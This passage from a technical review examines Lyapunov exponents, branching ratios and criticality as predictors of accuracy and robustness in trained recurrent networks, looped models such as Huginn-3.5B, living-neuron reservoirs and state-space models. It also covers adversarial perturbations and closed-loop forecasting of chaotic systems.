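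A network can settle into a stable state and still give wrong answers. One version of CoRE lacked the connections that link cells in the same row, column or box of a Sudoku board. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was about −0.17, well inside the settling range, but it solved no puzzles. Its training accuracy was also zero, which was enough to reject it without computing the exponent.

Other failures are harder to detect. When Viakhirev and colleagues made the penalty 20 times as strong as usual, CoRE's largest exponent fell to between −0.26 and −0.36. It still solved all the training problems but none of the harder boards, probably because it stopped too soon. At an exponent of −0.3, movement falls below 1 per cent of its initial size within 16 iterations, whereas successful networks needed up to about 20 iterations for the hardest boards. After training on many transformed copies of the boards,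 CoRE still settled and solved the training problems, but its accuracy on harder boards fell from 34 to 5 per cent. In this case the exponents became more equal, so the change was visible in the spread of the spectrum.

Settling networks could safely run for longer than they had in training, but they rarely solved problems that needed many more steps. In another experiment, Viakhirev and colleagues trained CoRE on addition with 8 iterations and tested it on longer runs of carries. Only 1 of 25 networks solved more than half of the problems with 16 carries, and none did so with 28.

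### A large language model at the edge

Viakhirev and colleagues also measured Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that applies the same block repeatedly before it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They followed its state for 2,585 tokens across seven kinds of task, and it never settled. Each iteration multiplied the size of a small disturbance by 1.000 ± 0.003, so the largest Lyapunov exponent was almost exactly zero.

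Layer normalisation may partly explain this exponent. It rescales the state to a standard size after each update, which makes an exponent near zero likely whatever the network computes. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore based their conclusion on how far the state moved between iterations. This distance did not shrink, although a network with the same normalisation could still come to rest.

Huginn's Lyapunov exponent puts it as close to the edge of chaos as a network could be, but many extra iterations did not help it. On a test of carrying in addition, it was right 31 per cent of the time after 4 iterations, 69 per cent after 8 and never after 32 or more, when it gave the same wrong token for every problem. In other tests its answer did stop changing. This took no longer on harder problems, although one would expect it to if the extra iterations were working towards a solution.

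They then trained a small add-on to keep the model's state at later iterations close to its state after 8 iterations. With it, the model copied digits perfectly even after 128 iterations, where the original had failed completely. The add-on never raised accuracy above the original model's best, and as in the small networks, it was easier to stop extra iterations from lowering accuracy than to make them improve it.

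### Are the best networks just inside the stable side?

Many of these results suggest that good networks have a slightly negative exponent. On Sudoku, CoRE worked at −0.06 and failed at +0.10 and −0.3. Of the 304 runs, 19 succeeded on harder problems in which a solution spreads step by step from known facts. Their median exponent was −0.047, compared with +0.009 for the other runs, and none of the 19 was drifting. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the best target is the slowest rate at which a network still settles. By their cutoffs, though, at least 10 of the 19 were marginal rather than settling, because the median is above the −0.05 cutoff for settling.

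Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, found exponents of the opposite sign. They trained networks that repeatedly apply self-attention, the operation by which a Transformer updates each item of its input using a weighted average of all the items. The networks learned from easy Sudoku puzzles and were tested on harder ones with fewer given digits. Accuracy was high only when the largest exponent was close to zero, and in the successful networks it was about 0.1. A network of the same type trained on language had an exponent of 0.196.

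Viakhirev and colleagues would class such networks as drifting, yet extra iterations improved their accuracy on the harder puzzles. Tomihari and Karakida trained these networks with an added term that favours convergence. As they strengthened the term, both the mean exponent and accuracy fell.

The size of these positive exponents is uncertain because each comes from only 16 iterations on one random example. Temporary growth, which can occur even in a stable network, has a large effect on the estimate over so few steps. If a network amplifies a disturbance fivefold once and then leaves its size unchanged, the estimate is (ln 5)/16, or about 0.10, although the true exponent is zero. Fivefold growth is realistic, since the successful Sudoku networks of Viakhirev and colleagues could amplify some disturbances by more than that in a single step. But Tomihari and Karakida also ran one network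 for 10,000 iterations from two nearly identical states, and the distance between them grew exponentially, so at least that network was chaotic.

The comparison with less successful networks is weaker. Tomihari and Karakida trained the successful networks for up to 100 passes through the data. They trained the versions without normalisation, and those with weights constrained to make them converge, for only one pass because longer training was unstable. Their low accuracy may therefore be due to too little training rather than an exponent too far from zero.

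A chaotic state can still give a stable answer if the chaos is confined to directions that do not affect the readout. Viakhirev and colleagues found a similar case when they trained a generic looped network on two further tasks. Its largest exponent was about +0.02 on both. When it added numbers of increasing length, its answer stopped changing after about 5 iterations, although its state kept changing. When it computed running totals of a string of bits, extra iterations reduced its accuracy from 100 to 65 per cent. No cutoff on the largest exponent could separate the two tasks, because the calculation of the exponent does not include the readout.

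Strongly contracting networks often perform poorly on harder problems, and a clearly negative exponent makes extra iterations safe. Within about 0.1 of zero, the sign of the exponent does not reliably predict accuracy, so the evidence supports a looser claim than "just inside the stable side".

### Correlation, small tasks and short measurements

An exponent measured after training partly reflects the training. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks, with initial gains from 0 to 3, to remember two stimuli and reproduce them after a delay. The networks with high gains started out chaotic, but training quickly made them stable, and they learned faster than the others. Someone who measured only the finished networks would have linked stability with success, even though a chaotic start had been an advantage. Mastrovito and colleagues, by contrast, found that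 strongly chaotic networks changed little in training, so the task or the training method seems to affect how much of a network's initial dynamics survives.

The number of runs also overstates the independent evidence, because many runs share a task and a design and differ only in their random starting weights. When Viakhirev and colleagues allowed for this, the link between settling and safety remained statistically significant, but the link between settling and higher accuracy from extra iterations did not.

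Most of the tasks were small and artificial. Viakhirev and colleagues trained each of their small looped networks on at most a few thousand examples, and all their Sudoku boards came from one generator. *War and Peace* and the motion-capture recordings are real data, but their tests used new samples of the same kind, not harder or longer problems. Huginn is the only large model in these studies, and its exponent did not vary enough between tokens to predict anything.

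Finally, exponents measured over short runs can be wrong by about as much as the cutoffs between classes. Over 16 steps, a single temporary doubling of a disturbance raises the estimate by 0.043, which is almost enough to move a network from the middle of the marginal class to the drifting class. Viakhirev and colleagues found that the three classes ranked in the same order with cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.10 as with 0.05, so their comparison of groups doesn't depend on the exact value. For a single network close to a cutoff, it would be safer to repeat the measurement over longer runs and many inputs, and to check directly whether its answers persist through extra iterations.

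## Activity cascades and the branching ratio in trained networks

The usual ways of measuring a network's Lyapunov exponent require either its equations or two copies that can start from almost the same state. The branching ratio m, the average number of units that one active unit activates at the next step, can be estimated from a recording of activity, which is often all that neuroscientists have. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimated m in trained LSTMs. In their smallest networks, m rose during training and peaked at about when test loss was lowest. Larger networks had a lower m but were about equally accurate.

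### Turning activations into cascades

A neuron emits brief pulses, so it is fairly clear when it is active. An LSTM unit always has some value between −1 and 1. Ren and Feng therefore converted these values into counts, one input text at a time:

1. Record every unit's activation at each step, leaving out the first steps, which still depend on the starting state.
2. Subtract the unit's average over the text, divide by its standard deviation and ignore the sign.
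3. Call the unit active if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 1.5.
4. Count the active units at each step.
5. Treat each unbroken run of steps with at least one active unit as a cascade, which neuroscientists call an avalanche. Its size is the sum of the counts.

For example, the counts 0, 2, 3, 1, 0 contain one cascade of size 6. A unit is active when its value is unusually high or low for that unit in that text. The procedure doesn't show whether one unit's activity caused another's, since a single striking word may affect several units at once.

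### Estimating m from a recording

In a steadily active network, the ratio of active units at one step to those at the step before is close to 1 whatever the branching ratio m is, but regressing each count on the previous one can recover m. Suppose m is 0.9 and input activates an average of 10 further units per step. If 120 units are active at one step, the expected number at the next is 0.9 × 120 + 10 = 118. If 80 are active, it is 82. The slope of the line through these two points is 36/40, or 0.9, and would be the same for any constant average input.

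Recording only some of the units makes this slope far too low. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, simulated a network with m = 0.9 and got a slope of 0.312 from 10 per cent of the units and 0.047 from 1 per cent. The slope is the covariance between successive counts divided by their variance. Partial sampling adds random fluctuations that increase the variance but not the covariance, because they are uncorrelated from one step to the next. A longer recording does not remove this bias.

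Wilting and Priesemann's solution, multistep regression, calculates the slope r_k between counts that are k steps apart, for several values of k. Partial sampling multiplies all these slopes by the same factor b:

r_k = b m^k

In the example with a first slope of 0.312, the next two are about 0.281 and 0.253. Each is 0.9 times the one before, so fitting the curve recovers m even if b is unknown. In the simulations, this worked when only one of the 10,000 units was recorded.

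In *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input*, de Heuvel, Wilting and colleagues (2020) showed that input that changes over time can mislead multistep regression even when one records every unit, because the activity also follows the rises and falls of the input. In an extreme case, the units respond only to the current input and never to one another, so the true m is 0. If the input's correlation with its own past falls by 10 per cent per step, the estimate of m is nevertheless 0.9.

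If the same input can be repeated many times, one can subtract the average response and analyse what remains. In recordings from monkeys, this correction lowered the median time constant from 239 to 214 milliseconds. In data on norovirus infections, it raised the estimate, so the bias can be in either direction.

The correction doesn't work for an LSTM in normal use. The network is deterministic, so every repetition of a text produces the same activity and nothing remains after the subtraction. One could start each repetition from a different state, but the remaining differences would show how fast the effect of the starting state fades, which the largest Lyapunov exponent already measures for small differences.

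### Film reviews

Ren and Feng trained LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 35,000 reviews for training and 15,000 for testing. They trained 28 networks from different random seeds at each of nine sizes between 8 and 128 units. To estimate m, they averaged the correlations over all test reviews and fitted b m^k to the averages at delays of up to 10 steps.

In the small networks, m rose throughout training and approached 0.9 near the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest test loss. Larger networks had a lower m. Ren and Feng found the same pattern when they added up the standardised activations instead of using a threshold to count active units, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

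They describe the small networks as near-critical, which is a loose use of the term. At m = 0.9, excess activity halves in under seven tokens, while a review can have 500. Wilting and Priesemann found a median m of 0.984 in recordings from rats, cats and monkeys, and still concluded that these brains do not operate at criticality. The two values are not directly comparable, because m depends on the length of the time step.

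The input may also have affected the estimates. Neighbouring words in a review are related, and Ren and Feng padded short reviews to 500 tokens, which adds unchanging input. Both could create correlations that don't come from units activating one another. All the networks received the same reviews, so the comparison between sizes is probably more reliable than the value of 0.9, although networks of different sizes may respond to the same input differently.

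Multistep regression also assumes that the recorded activity is, on average, proportional to the full activity. Ren and Feng recorded only the units' outputs and treated the LSTM's internal memory, the cell state, as unobserved units. But the cell state isn't a random sample of similar units, so the correction for partial sampling may not apply.

### A predictor across sizes, or a signal to stop training

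Most of the networks reached a test accuracy of about 87 per cent, whatever their size. Using m to choose between a network of 8 units and one of 128 would have favoured the smaller one without improving accuracy. Ren and Feng suggest that the lower m of large networks could be related to slower training, since a few of them reached their best epoch later, though most did not.

m can fall without any loss of useful memory. Suppose 8 units keep 90 per cent of a deviation at each step, and a larger network adds 120 independent units that keep only 50 per cent. If all units vary equally, the correlation of the total activity from one step to the next falls from 0.9 to 0.525. But the classifier receives each unit separately, so it can still use the 8 slow ones.

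For networks of a given size, m might indicate when to stop training. The evidence comes from the small networks, where average m was highest near the best epoch. But m mostly rose and then levelled off, as many quantities do during training, and a stopping rule would need a change that is visible in a single run as it happens. Ren and Feng did not test such a rule. They also used epoch 30 to represent the best epoch for all networks, although the actual best epoch varied.

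Test loss is also easier to obtain than m. Both require running the network on held-out reviews, but the loss needs no further analysis. The one clear advantage of m is that it doesn't require labels, so it would be most useful when the correct answers are unknown.

Ren and Feng excluded up to four of the 28 networks at each size because they had no usable m. In some, the activations were no longer valid numbers. In others, all the units oscillated together between two states, which makes the correlation alternate between negative and positive, a pattern no m between 0 and 1 can reproduce. Both problems were more common in large networks. A practitioner would want a diagnostic to flag such networks, so this method would need a separate check for them.

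### Why power-law cascades are weak evidence

In a critical branching process, the number of cascades of size S falls as S^(−3/2), so cascades have no typical size. Researchers often take such a power law as a sign of criticality. Ren and Feng found a power law, up to a cutoff, only in their smallest networks, which had 8 units. In networks with 16 to 128 units, cascade sizes did not follow a power law early in training or at epoch 30.

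Even in the smallest networks, the fitted exponent changed substantially when Ren and Feng changed the threshold, whereas the theory predicts 3/2 at every threshold. Raising the threshold also decreases exponents in the model of neural activity in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023), but increases them in the physical model in *Effect of thresholding on avalanches and their clustering for interfaces* (2022), so no general correction can recover the "true" exponent.

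The number of units also affects the cascades directly. If activations followed a normal distribution, each unit would exceed a threshold of 1.5 about 13 per cent of the time. With 8 independent units, about a third of steps would be silent. With 128, only about one step in 100 million would be silent, so a cascade would almost never end. Real units are correlated, which makes silence more common, but a large network could still lack a power law just because it has more units. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* mentions the same difficulty in recordings from real neurons, where even modest populations are never completely silent.

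Power laws can also arise without criticality. According to *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015), large systems of weakly correlated units can produce the exponents expected at criticality for cascade size and duration. Priesemann and Shriki (2018), in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, showed that units that fire independently can produce approximate power laws if they share a slowly varying input. The units of an LSTM also share an input, because they all receive the same words.

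Ren and Feng's explanation doesn't require a critical network either. They found that correlations lasted much longer than a single m allows, and proposed that each review has its own m. For example, if m is 0.5 for half of the reviews and 0.98 for the rest, the average correlation is 0.74 after one step and still 0.18 after 50. With a single m of 0.74, the correlation after 50 steps would be less than a millionth. In their model, m is below 1 for every review, and the power law they observed appears only when one pools the cascades from all reviews.

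Finally, a network with critical cascades need not be at the edge of chaos. Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, tuned a network of 128 simulated spiking neurons until its cascades passed several tests of criticality, including the predicted relation between the cascade exponents. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was clearly positive, and almost the same as with weaker or stronger connections. The chaos came mainly from one neuron that fired spontaneously. Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), in *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, varied the networks and their neurons and again found that critical cascades and the edge of chaos did not occur together. They can coincide in principle, as *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) points out, but one can't infer the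 Lyapunov exponent from the cascades.

### Cascades through the layers of feedforward networks

Similar studies exist for deep feedforward networks, where layers take the place of time steps. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) examined 80 trained image classifiers. Its "branching parameter" σ is the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer, not the number of units that one unit activates. Networks with σ closer to 1 and a largest exponent closer to zero were more accurate. These two measures explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for measures of network size.

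However, σ can't determine accuracy by itself. Doubling all the weights and biases of the output layer doubles σ without changing which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. The correlation may instead arise because better designs and training methods also happen to keep the outputs moderate.

*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) later tested a rule that changes the dynamics directly. The rule strengthens the incoming connections of units that respond too weakly to differences between images, and weakens those of units that respond too strongly. On its own, it brought σ to 1 and the exponent to zero, whether they started above or below those values. When Vock and Meisel combined it with gradient descent on handwritten digits, strengthening the rule kept the network closer to criticality but lowered test accuracy. Gradient descent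 alone made the network increasingly unstable but gave the best accuracy. The rule's updates probably interfered with learning, since Vock and Meisel had improved accuracy on the same digits in 2025 by adding a penalty on the exponent to the training loss. The method used to bring a network to criticality therefore also affects its accuracy.

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, studied cascades in untrained random networks. A cascade's duration is the number of layers over which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. In networks 3,000 layers deep, cascade sizes and durations followed power laws whose exponents were related roughly as theory predicts. The power laws themselves are weaker evidence than they appear, because Ghavasieh and colleagues chose the weight variance that made the plots straightest.

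Ghavasieh and colleagues' more useful result concerns susceptibility, which here means how much the average cascade size changes when the weight variance changes slightly. They trained 300-layer networks starting from many combinations of weight and bias variance. Training began to succeed close to where susceptibility peaked, and for handwritten digits the two locations had a correlation of 0.98. Many networks on the edge of chaos trained poorly because their biases varied too much. Susceptibility was therefore the better guide to trainability, but the comparison used accuracy on the training data. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not expect networks to stay near criticality after training, so the result doesn't support measuring the branching ratio m in trained networks.

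### Screening living neurons

A reservoir computer can also use living neurons, whose connections nobody can fully set or measure. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) grew neurons from mouse stem cells on arrays of 128 electrodes and made them sensitive to light, so that light pulses could serve as input. Cultures grown in the same way behaved very differently from one another, so Kim and colleagues looked for a way to identify good ones before training a readout.

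They used more than 500 recordings of spontaneous activity, each at least five minutes long, to calculate the branching ratio, the number of independent states (kernel rank), the spectral radius and the strength of information flow between neurons. They also sorted the cultures into four types by how synchronised their activity was and how often they produced bursts. The task was to tell apart ten patterns of 1 to 10 light pulses within 900 milliseconds.

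| Type | Share of cultures | Spontaneous activity | Accuracy in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | uncoordinated | poor |
| B | 32% | partly synchronised, a burst about every 10 seconds | mediocre |
| C | 44% | partly synchronised, a burst about every second | about 80% on average |
| D | 17% | strongly synchronised, regular bursts | second best |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the measures predict performance. Type C did best and type A did worst, as the measures predicted, but type B did worse than type D, even though type B's values were about as good as type C's and type D's activity was less varied. They attribute this to timing, because a culture that bursts every 10 seconds is too slow for patterns that last one second. A measure of spontaneous activity can reveal this mismatch only if one compares it with the task.

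Kim and colleagues did not test how well the branching ratio predicts accuracy without the other measures, so its own contribution is unknown. They could not report the ratio for type A cultures, which had no coherent bursts. One could test its contribution by comparing cultures of the same type and burst rate to see whether those with a ratio closer to 1 classify more accurately.

The screening also did not prevent later failure. Accuracy fell markedly after one to two hours in all types, as the cultures drifted from the state in which the readout was trained. A weak periodic light kept the bursts regular and extended the time above 60 per cent accuracy to about six hours. Measuring the branching ratio repeatedly during these hours could show whether it changes before accuracy does.

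### Untested on shifted data

A label-free measure would be especially useful when a network receives data unlike its training data, such as when an LSTM trained on film reviews has to classify restaurant reviews. No published study appears to show that m predicts failure in this situation. Ren and Feng tested only film reviews from the same collection. Vock and Meisel's 2025 experiments included networks that failed after learning many tasks in succession or after repeated training on their own outputs, but these networks were feedforward, and Vock and Meisel tracked the failures with Lyapunov exponents rather than m.

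The closest test on shifted data uses a different measure. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts abrupt reorganisations during the training of image classifiers. The count correlated with accuracy on ordinary test images but less strongly with accuracy on corrupted ones, so a measure that works on familiar data can be less reliable after a shift.

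One could test whether m predicts failure by training many LSTMs of the same size on film reviews and estimating m on unlabelled reviews of other kinds. If it does, the networks whose m changes most should also lose the most accuracy. But m also reflects correlations in the text, so it could change merely because restaurant reviews are written differently. Comparing networks on the same new reviews would partly control for this. To be useful, m would also have to predict failure better than the networks' confidence in their answers, which can also be measured without labels.

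## Tests of robustness to disturbance and of long-run forecasting

A negative Lyapunov exponent means that a tiny disturbance to the network's state eventually dies out. Users usually need to know how wrong the output can get before then, or when the input is always noisy, or when an attacker chooses the noise. If a network forecasts by running on its own predictions, every error also becomes part of the next input. In all these situations a network can fail seriously without its exponents showing it, though in forecasting the exponents also reveal some failures that ordinary test scores hide.

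### Why a long-run average doesn't limit the damage

The exponent is an average, so it can be negative even when a disturbance grows a lot before it decays. This happens in the two-unit network with the weight of 10, and Carroll's polynomial reservoirs can diverge to infinity while the disturbance is growing.

Growth can also depend on the input. Suppose a small difference between two states doubles at every step with weak input and shrinks to a quarter at every step with strong input. If the two are equally common, the exponent is ½(ln 2 + ln ¼), or about −0.35, so small differences shrink in the long run. Ten weak inputs in a row would still multiply the difference by 1,024. In a random sequence, the first such run appears after about 2,000 steps on average, but an attacker who controls the input can produce one at any time.

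The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. In a large random network with gain 1, multiplying by the recurrent matrix once leaves the length of a randomly chosen disturbance roughly unchanged but doubles the length of the worst one. Random noise across hundreds of units almost never points in the worst direction, but an attacker who knows the weights can calculate it.

The exponent describes only how a network responds to tiny disturbances. The single unit with weight 1.5 has an exponent of −0.93, so small disturbances die out, but a strong enough pulse switches it permanently to its other stable state.

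### The cost of a persistent disturbance

To limit the damage from every possible disturbance, one needs a condition that holds at every step. Suppose that, whatever the input, each step multiplies the difference between any two states by at most c, where c is below 1. Suppose also that disturbing the input changes the next state by at most ε. If the disturbed and the undisturbed network start in the same state, the errors add up as they do for two networks with slightly different weights, and the distance between the states is always less than

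ε/(1 − c)

If the readout magnifies a change in the state by at most r, the output changes by less than rε/(1 − c), however long the sequence is.

A linear unit with weight c comes arbitrarily close to this limit if the disturbance is a constant offset. The table compares that case with independent random noise of standard deviation ε, which gives an error with standard deviation ε/√(1 − c²).

| Per-step factor c | Exponent | Limit for a constant offset | Standard deviation with random noise | Steps to reach 90% of the limit |
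|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2ε | 1.2ε | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 10ε | 2.3ε | 22 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 100ε | 7.1ε | 230 |

Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the unit's memory about ten times as long and the worst-case error ten times as large. Random noise does less harm because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The worst-case error is 1.7 times the error from random noise at c = 0.5 and 14 times at c = 0.99, so a test with random noise underestimates the damage an attacker could do, especially in networks near the edge.

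The factor c is not simply the exponential of the Lyapunov exponent. For the two-unit network, that exponential is 0.9, which would limit the error to 10ε, but a constant offset to the second unit shifts the first by 1,000 times as much. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) therefore includes a second constant, τ, in its definition of contraction. After t steps, the gap between two states is at most τα^t times the initial gap, so a large τ allows the gap to grow temporarily. The limit on the error then becomes τε/(1 − α).

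*BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that contraction guarantees that a network forgets its starting state under a common input, but does not by itself quantify how sensitive the network is to different inputs. The designs in *R2DN* (2025) therefore have a separate limit on how much a change in the input sequence can change the output sequence. The network in *BoBDeLaN* has both contraction and such a limit by construction, throughout training. *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) also proves a limit for different inputs, but it holds only if training has reduced a penalty for violating contraction to exactly zero. This is a weaker basis for trusting a network, since training rarely achieves this everywhere.

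### Attacks computed one step at a time

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed an attack that uses the network's own state. Earlier methods needed the complete input sequence before they could calculate a disturbance. This one needs only the current input and state, so an attacker could in principle apply it to a live signal such as speech. It works as follows:

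1. Choose a function V of the state that is low where the network ends up for the correct class and higher elsewhere.
2. At each step, calculate how a small change to the current input would change V.
3. Shift the input by a fixed small amount in the direction that raises V.

Each shift takes account of the earlier ones, because they have already changed the network's state. In one demonstration, a GRU with two hidden units sorted sine waves into two classes by their period. It classified one wave correctly with more than 95 per cent confidence, but after Deka and colleagues shifted each input value by 0.15, it chose the wrong class with more than 99 per cent confidence.

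They also derived an upper limit on how far a disturbance can move the network's state. The limit is proportional to the network's sensitivity to its input but grows exponentially with its accumulated sensitivity to its own state. They infer that the recurrent weights matter more for robustness than the input weights. But the limit is usually far too high because it uses the worst possible stretch at every step, so it keeps growing with sequence length even in a network that contracts.

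The attack doesn't require chaos, because the GRU's states approach one of two regions, one for each class, and the attack only has to push the state from the correct region into the other. How hard this is depends on the distance to the boundary between the regions and on how far the input can move the state, neither of which the Lyapunov exponent measures.

### Growth through the layers of image classifiers

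Kent (2022, *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*) linked attacks to chaos more directly, but in deep feedforward networks, treating layers as time steps. The networks classified photographs of food. Kent made tiny changes to the photographs, chosen to alter the output as much as possible, and tracked the resulting differences from layer to layer. In an 18-layer network, the differences grew about 747-fold between input and output, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.368 per layer (747 ≈ exp(18 × 0.368)).

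Kent's summary measure, the susceptibility ratio, is the size of the change in output divided by the size of the change in input, averaged over many images and attack sizes. It stayed fairly stable when attack size varied by a factor of 1,000, and Kent reports evidence that it is related to accuracy under attack.

The ratio was 781 for the 18-layer network and 847 for a similar one with 152 layers. If the deeper network had also had an exponent of 0.368 per layer, it would have amplified the changes by a factor of about 10^24. Its exponent was actually about 0.044, an eighth of the shallow network's, yet an attack changed its output slightly more. The total growth over a computation is thus more informative about attacks than the rate per step. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) makes the related point that transformers have so few layers that only finite-time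 versions of the exponent make sense for them.

Like Vock and Meisel's branching parameter σ, the susceptibility ratio depends on the scale of the output layer. That scale doesn't affect the classifications, so the ratio needs to be compared with the margin between the top two classes. The measured values also can't be applied to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and may receive a new disturbance at every step. The same measurement could be made on a recurrent network by running the attack for as many steps as the network will run in use and recording the largest change in its output.

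### State-space models under noise and attack

Recent tests have focused on state-space models, especially Mamba, which calculates the coefficients of its recurrence from the current input. Halloran and colleagues found that Mamba's largest exponent is never positive and inferred that the model is robust to small disturbances. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) tested whether making Mamba more stable also makes its forecasts more robust. They added a training penalty for violating a stability condition and compared forecasts on seven datasets, each at four forecast lengths.

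Zubić and Scaramuzza's penalty reduced the violations by about 92 per cent and raised the error on undisturbed data by less than 0.018 per cent. When they added noise or spikes to the input, or hid blocks of it, the penalty improved the internal measures of stability but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The penalty applied only to Mamba's recurrence, and a disturbance can also reach the output through the forecaster's other components, so a guarantee for the recurrence does not extend to the forecast.

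*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compared Mamba with a Transformer. An attack that shifted the inputs by 0.1 in the most harmful direction increased Mamba's squared error 17-fold, from 0.00184 to 0.03138, while the Transformer's error less than doubled. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 increased Mamba's error 18-fold. So if this Mamba had a non-positive exponent, that did not make its output insensitive to the input. The study rightly does not call the Transformer more robust, because neither model had meaningful skill at predicting returns, and disturbing the input would not affect a model that ignores it.

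In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) studied a forecaster called Spacetime, whose decoder takes its own predictions as input. They derived limits on the error an attacker can cause and found that this error rises when the network is unstable while receiving outside data, when it is unstable while running on its own output, and when the decoder state is larger. Training on attacked data reduced the error under attack by up to 10 per cent.

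In their set-up, an attack can be any size as long as it doesn't trigger an alarm. For a linear encoder, they describe an attack that makes the encoder's internal state grow very large while its effects on the output almost cancel out. The forecast fails once the state overflows or the attack stops. Whether such an attack exists depends on how the input reaches the output, so a network with only negative exponents can still be vulnerable.

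Disturbances to a network's weights are a separate danger. Anand and Pappas cite a study in which flipping one critical bit reduced a state-space model's accuracy from 74.64 per cent to zero. An exponent calculated before the flip does not predict this loss, because it describes the network with its original weights.

### Training with noise

Adding noise during training is a common way to make a network less sensitive. If f is the function the network computes and n is a small random disturbance with variance σ², then f(x + n) is about f(x) + f′(x)n. When the target stays the same, the noise raises the expected squared error by about σ²f′(x)², so training favours a smaller slope.

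*Stable by Construction* (2026) uses this effect to keep long forecasts of physical systems stable. Its analysis also shows that noise encourages stability only in the regions and directions it reaches. The penalty adds up the squared stretch over all directions, so in a network with many units, one strongly stretched direction may contribute little to the total, even though an attacker needs only one such direction.

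*Variational Adaptive Noise and Dropout towards Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adds noise to the hidden state and pulls it towards the state inferred from the latest input alone. This makes the network more stable by weakening its dependence on older inputs, so it remembers less, as it would if it were moved away from the edge of chaos.

### When a network runs on its own predictions

In closed-loop forecasting, the network first learns to predict the next value from real data, then receives each of its predictions as the next input. Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, notes that these forecasts can fail even when the error one step ahead is very small. They often end at a fixed point or in a repeating cycle that the real system doesn't have.

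One reason is that closing the loop changes the network's dynamics. If O is the readout matrix, the prediction Ox(t) takes the place of the input u(t), and the update becomes

x(t+1) = tanh((W + VO) x(t) + b)

The recurrent matrix is now W + VO instead of W, so the exponent measured with real input no longer describes the network.

Suppose a linear unit x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5u(t) is trained to predict a constant signal. Its state settles at the signal's value, so the ideal readout weight is 1. If training gives 1.02, each one-step prediction is off by only 2 per cent. But in the closed loop the state grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.02 = 1.01 at each step, and after 500 steps the forecast is about 145 times the correct value. With a weight of 0.98, the forecast shrinks to less than 1 per cent of the correct value over the same period. The exponent under real input is −0.69 for both weights.

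### Chaotic targets need a positive exponent

To forecast a chaotic system, the same network weights should give a negative largest Lyapunov exponent under real input and a positive one in closed loop, where the network's predictions become its input. The exponent under real input should be negative so that the influence of the network's arbitrary starting state fades before the forecast begins. In closed loop, a negative exponent would make the network settle at a fixed point or in a cycle, which a chaotic system does not do. In the Lorenz system, for example, nearby states separate exponentially at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time, and a network that reproduces the system must separate them at the same rate.

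*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that the gradients of a chaotic network always grow without limit, whereas those of a network that converges to a stable fixed point or cycle stay bounded. At the Lorenz system's exponent, a gradient grows by a factor of exp(9.1), or about 9,000, over 10 units of time. The proof covers LSTMs and GRUs as well as standard networks, so gates don't prevent this growth. Forcing every exponent to be zero or negative would prevent it, but the network could then no longer reproduce a chaotic system.

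Their remedy is to correct the state from the data at regular intervals during training, which also cuts off the gradient. If the corrections come too often, the network never learns the system's slower behaviour. If they are too rare, the gradients explode. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest an interval of

ln 2/λ

where λ is the largest exponent of the data. This is the time a small error takes to double, about 0.76 units for the Lorenz system. The best intervals agreed well with the formula for simulated systems and for temperature records from a German weather station. Limiting the size of the gradients worked much worse, even in LSTMs. So did cutting the data into pieces of the right length without correcting the state.

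This is one of the more useful applications of a Lyapunov exponent because it sets a training parameter in advance. However, the exponent is a property of the data, and the formula does not involve bringing the network to the edge of chaos.

Chaos also makes long-run forecasts hard to score. Even in a perfect model of the Lorenz system, an initial error of one part in a million grows as large as the system's normal variation after about 15 units of time. Researchers therefore compare long-run properties of the forecast and the true system, such as the region the states visit and the strength of each frequency.

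### How fast a reservoir has to forget

The Lorenz system also has a strongly negative exponent, −14.6, which describes how fast its states return to the attractor, the set of states it visits in the long run. Hart tested when a reservoir reproduces this exponent in closed loop. For each spectral radius, Hart trained 1,000 reservoirs of 300 tanh units and kept the ten whose output had the most accurate frequencies. All of these had the correct positive and zero exponents, but the negative one was accurate only if the reservoir's largest exponent under real input was well below −14.6.

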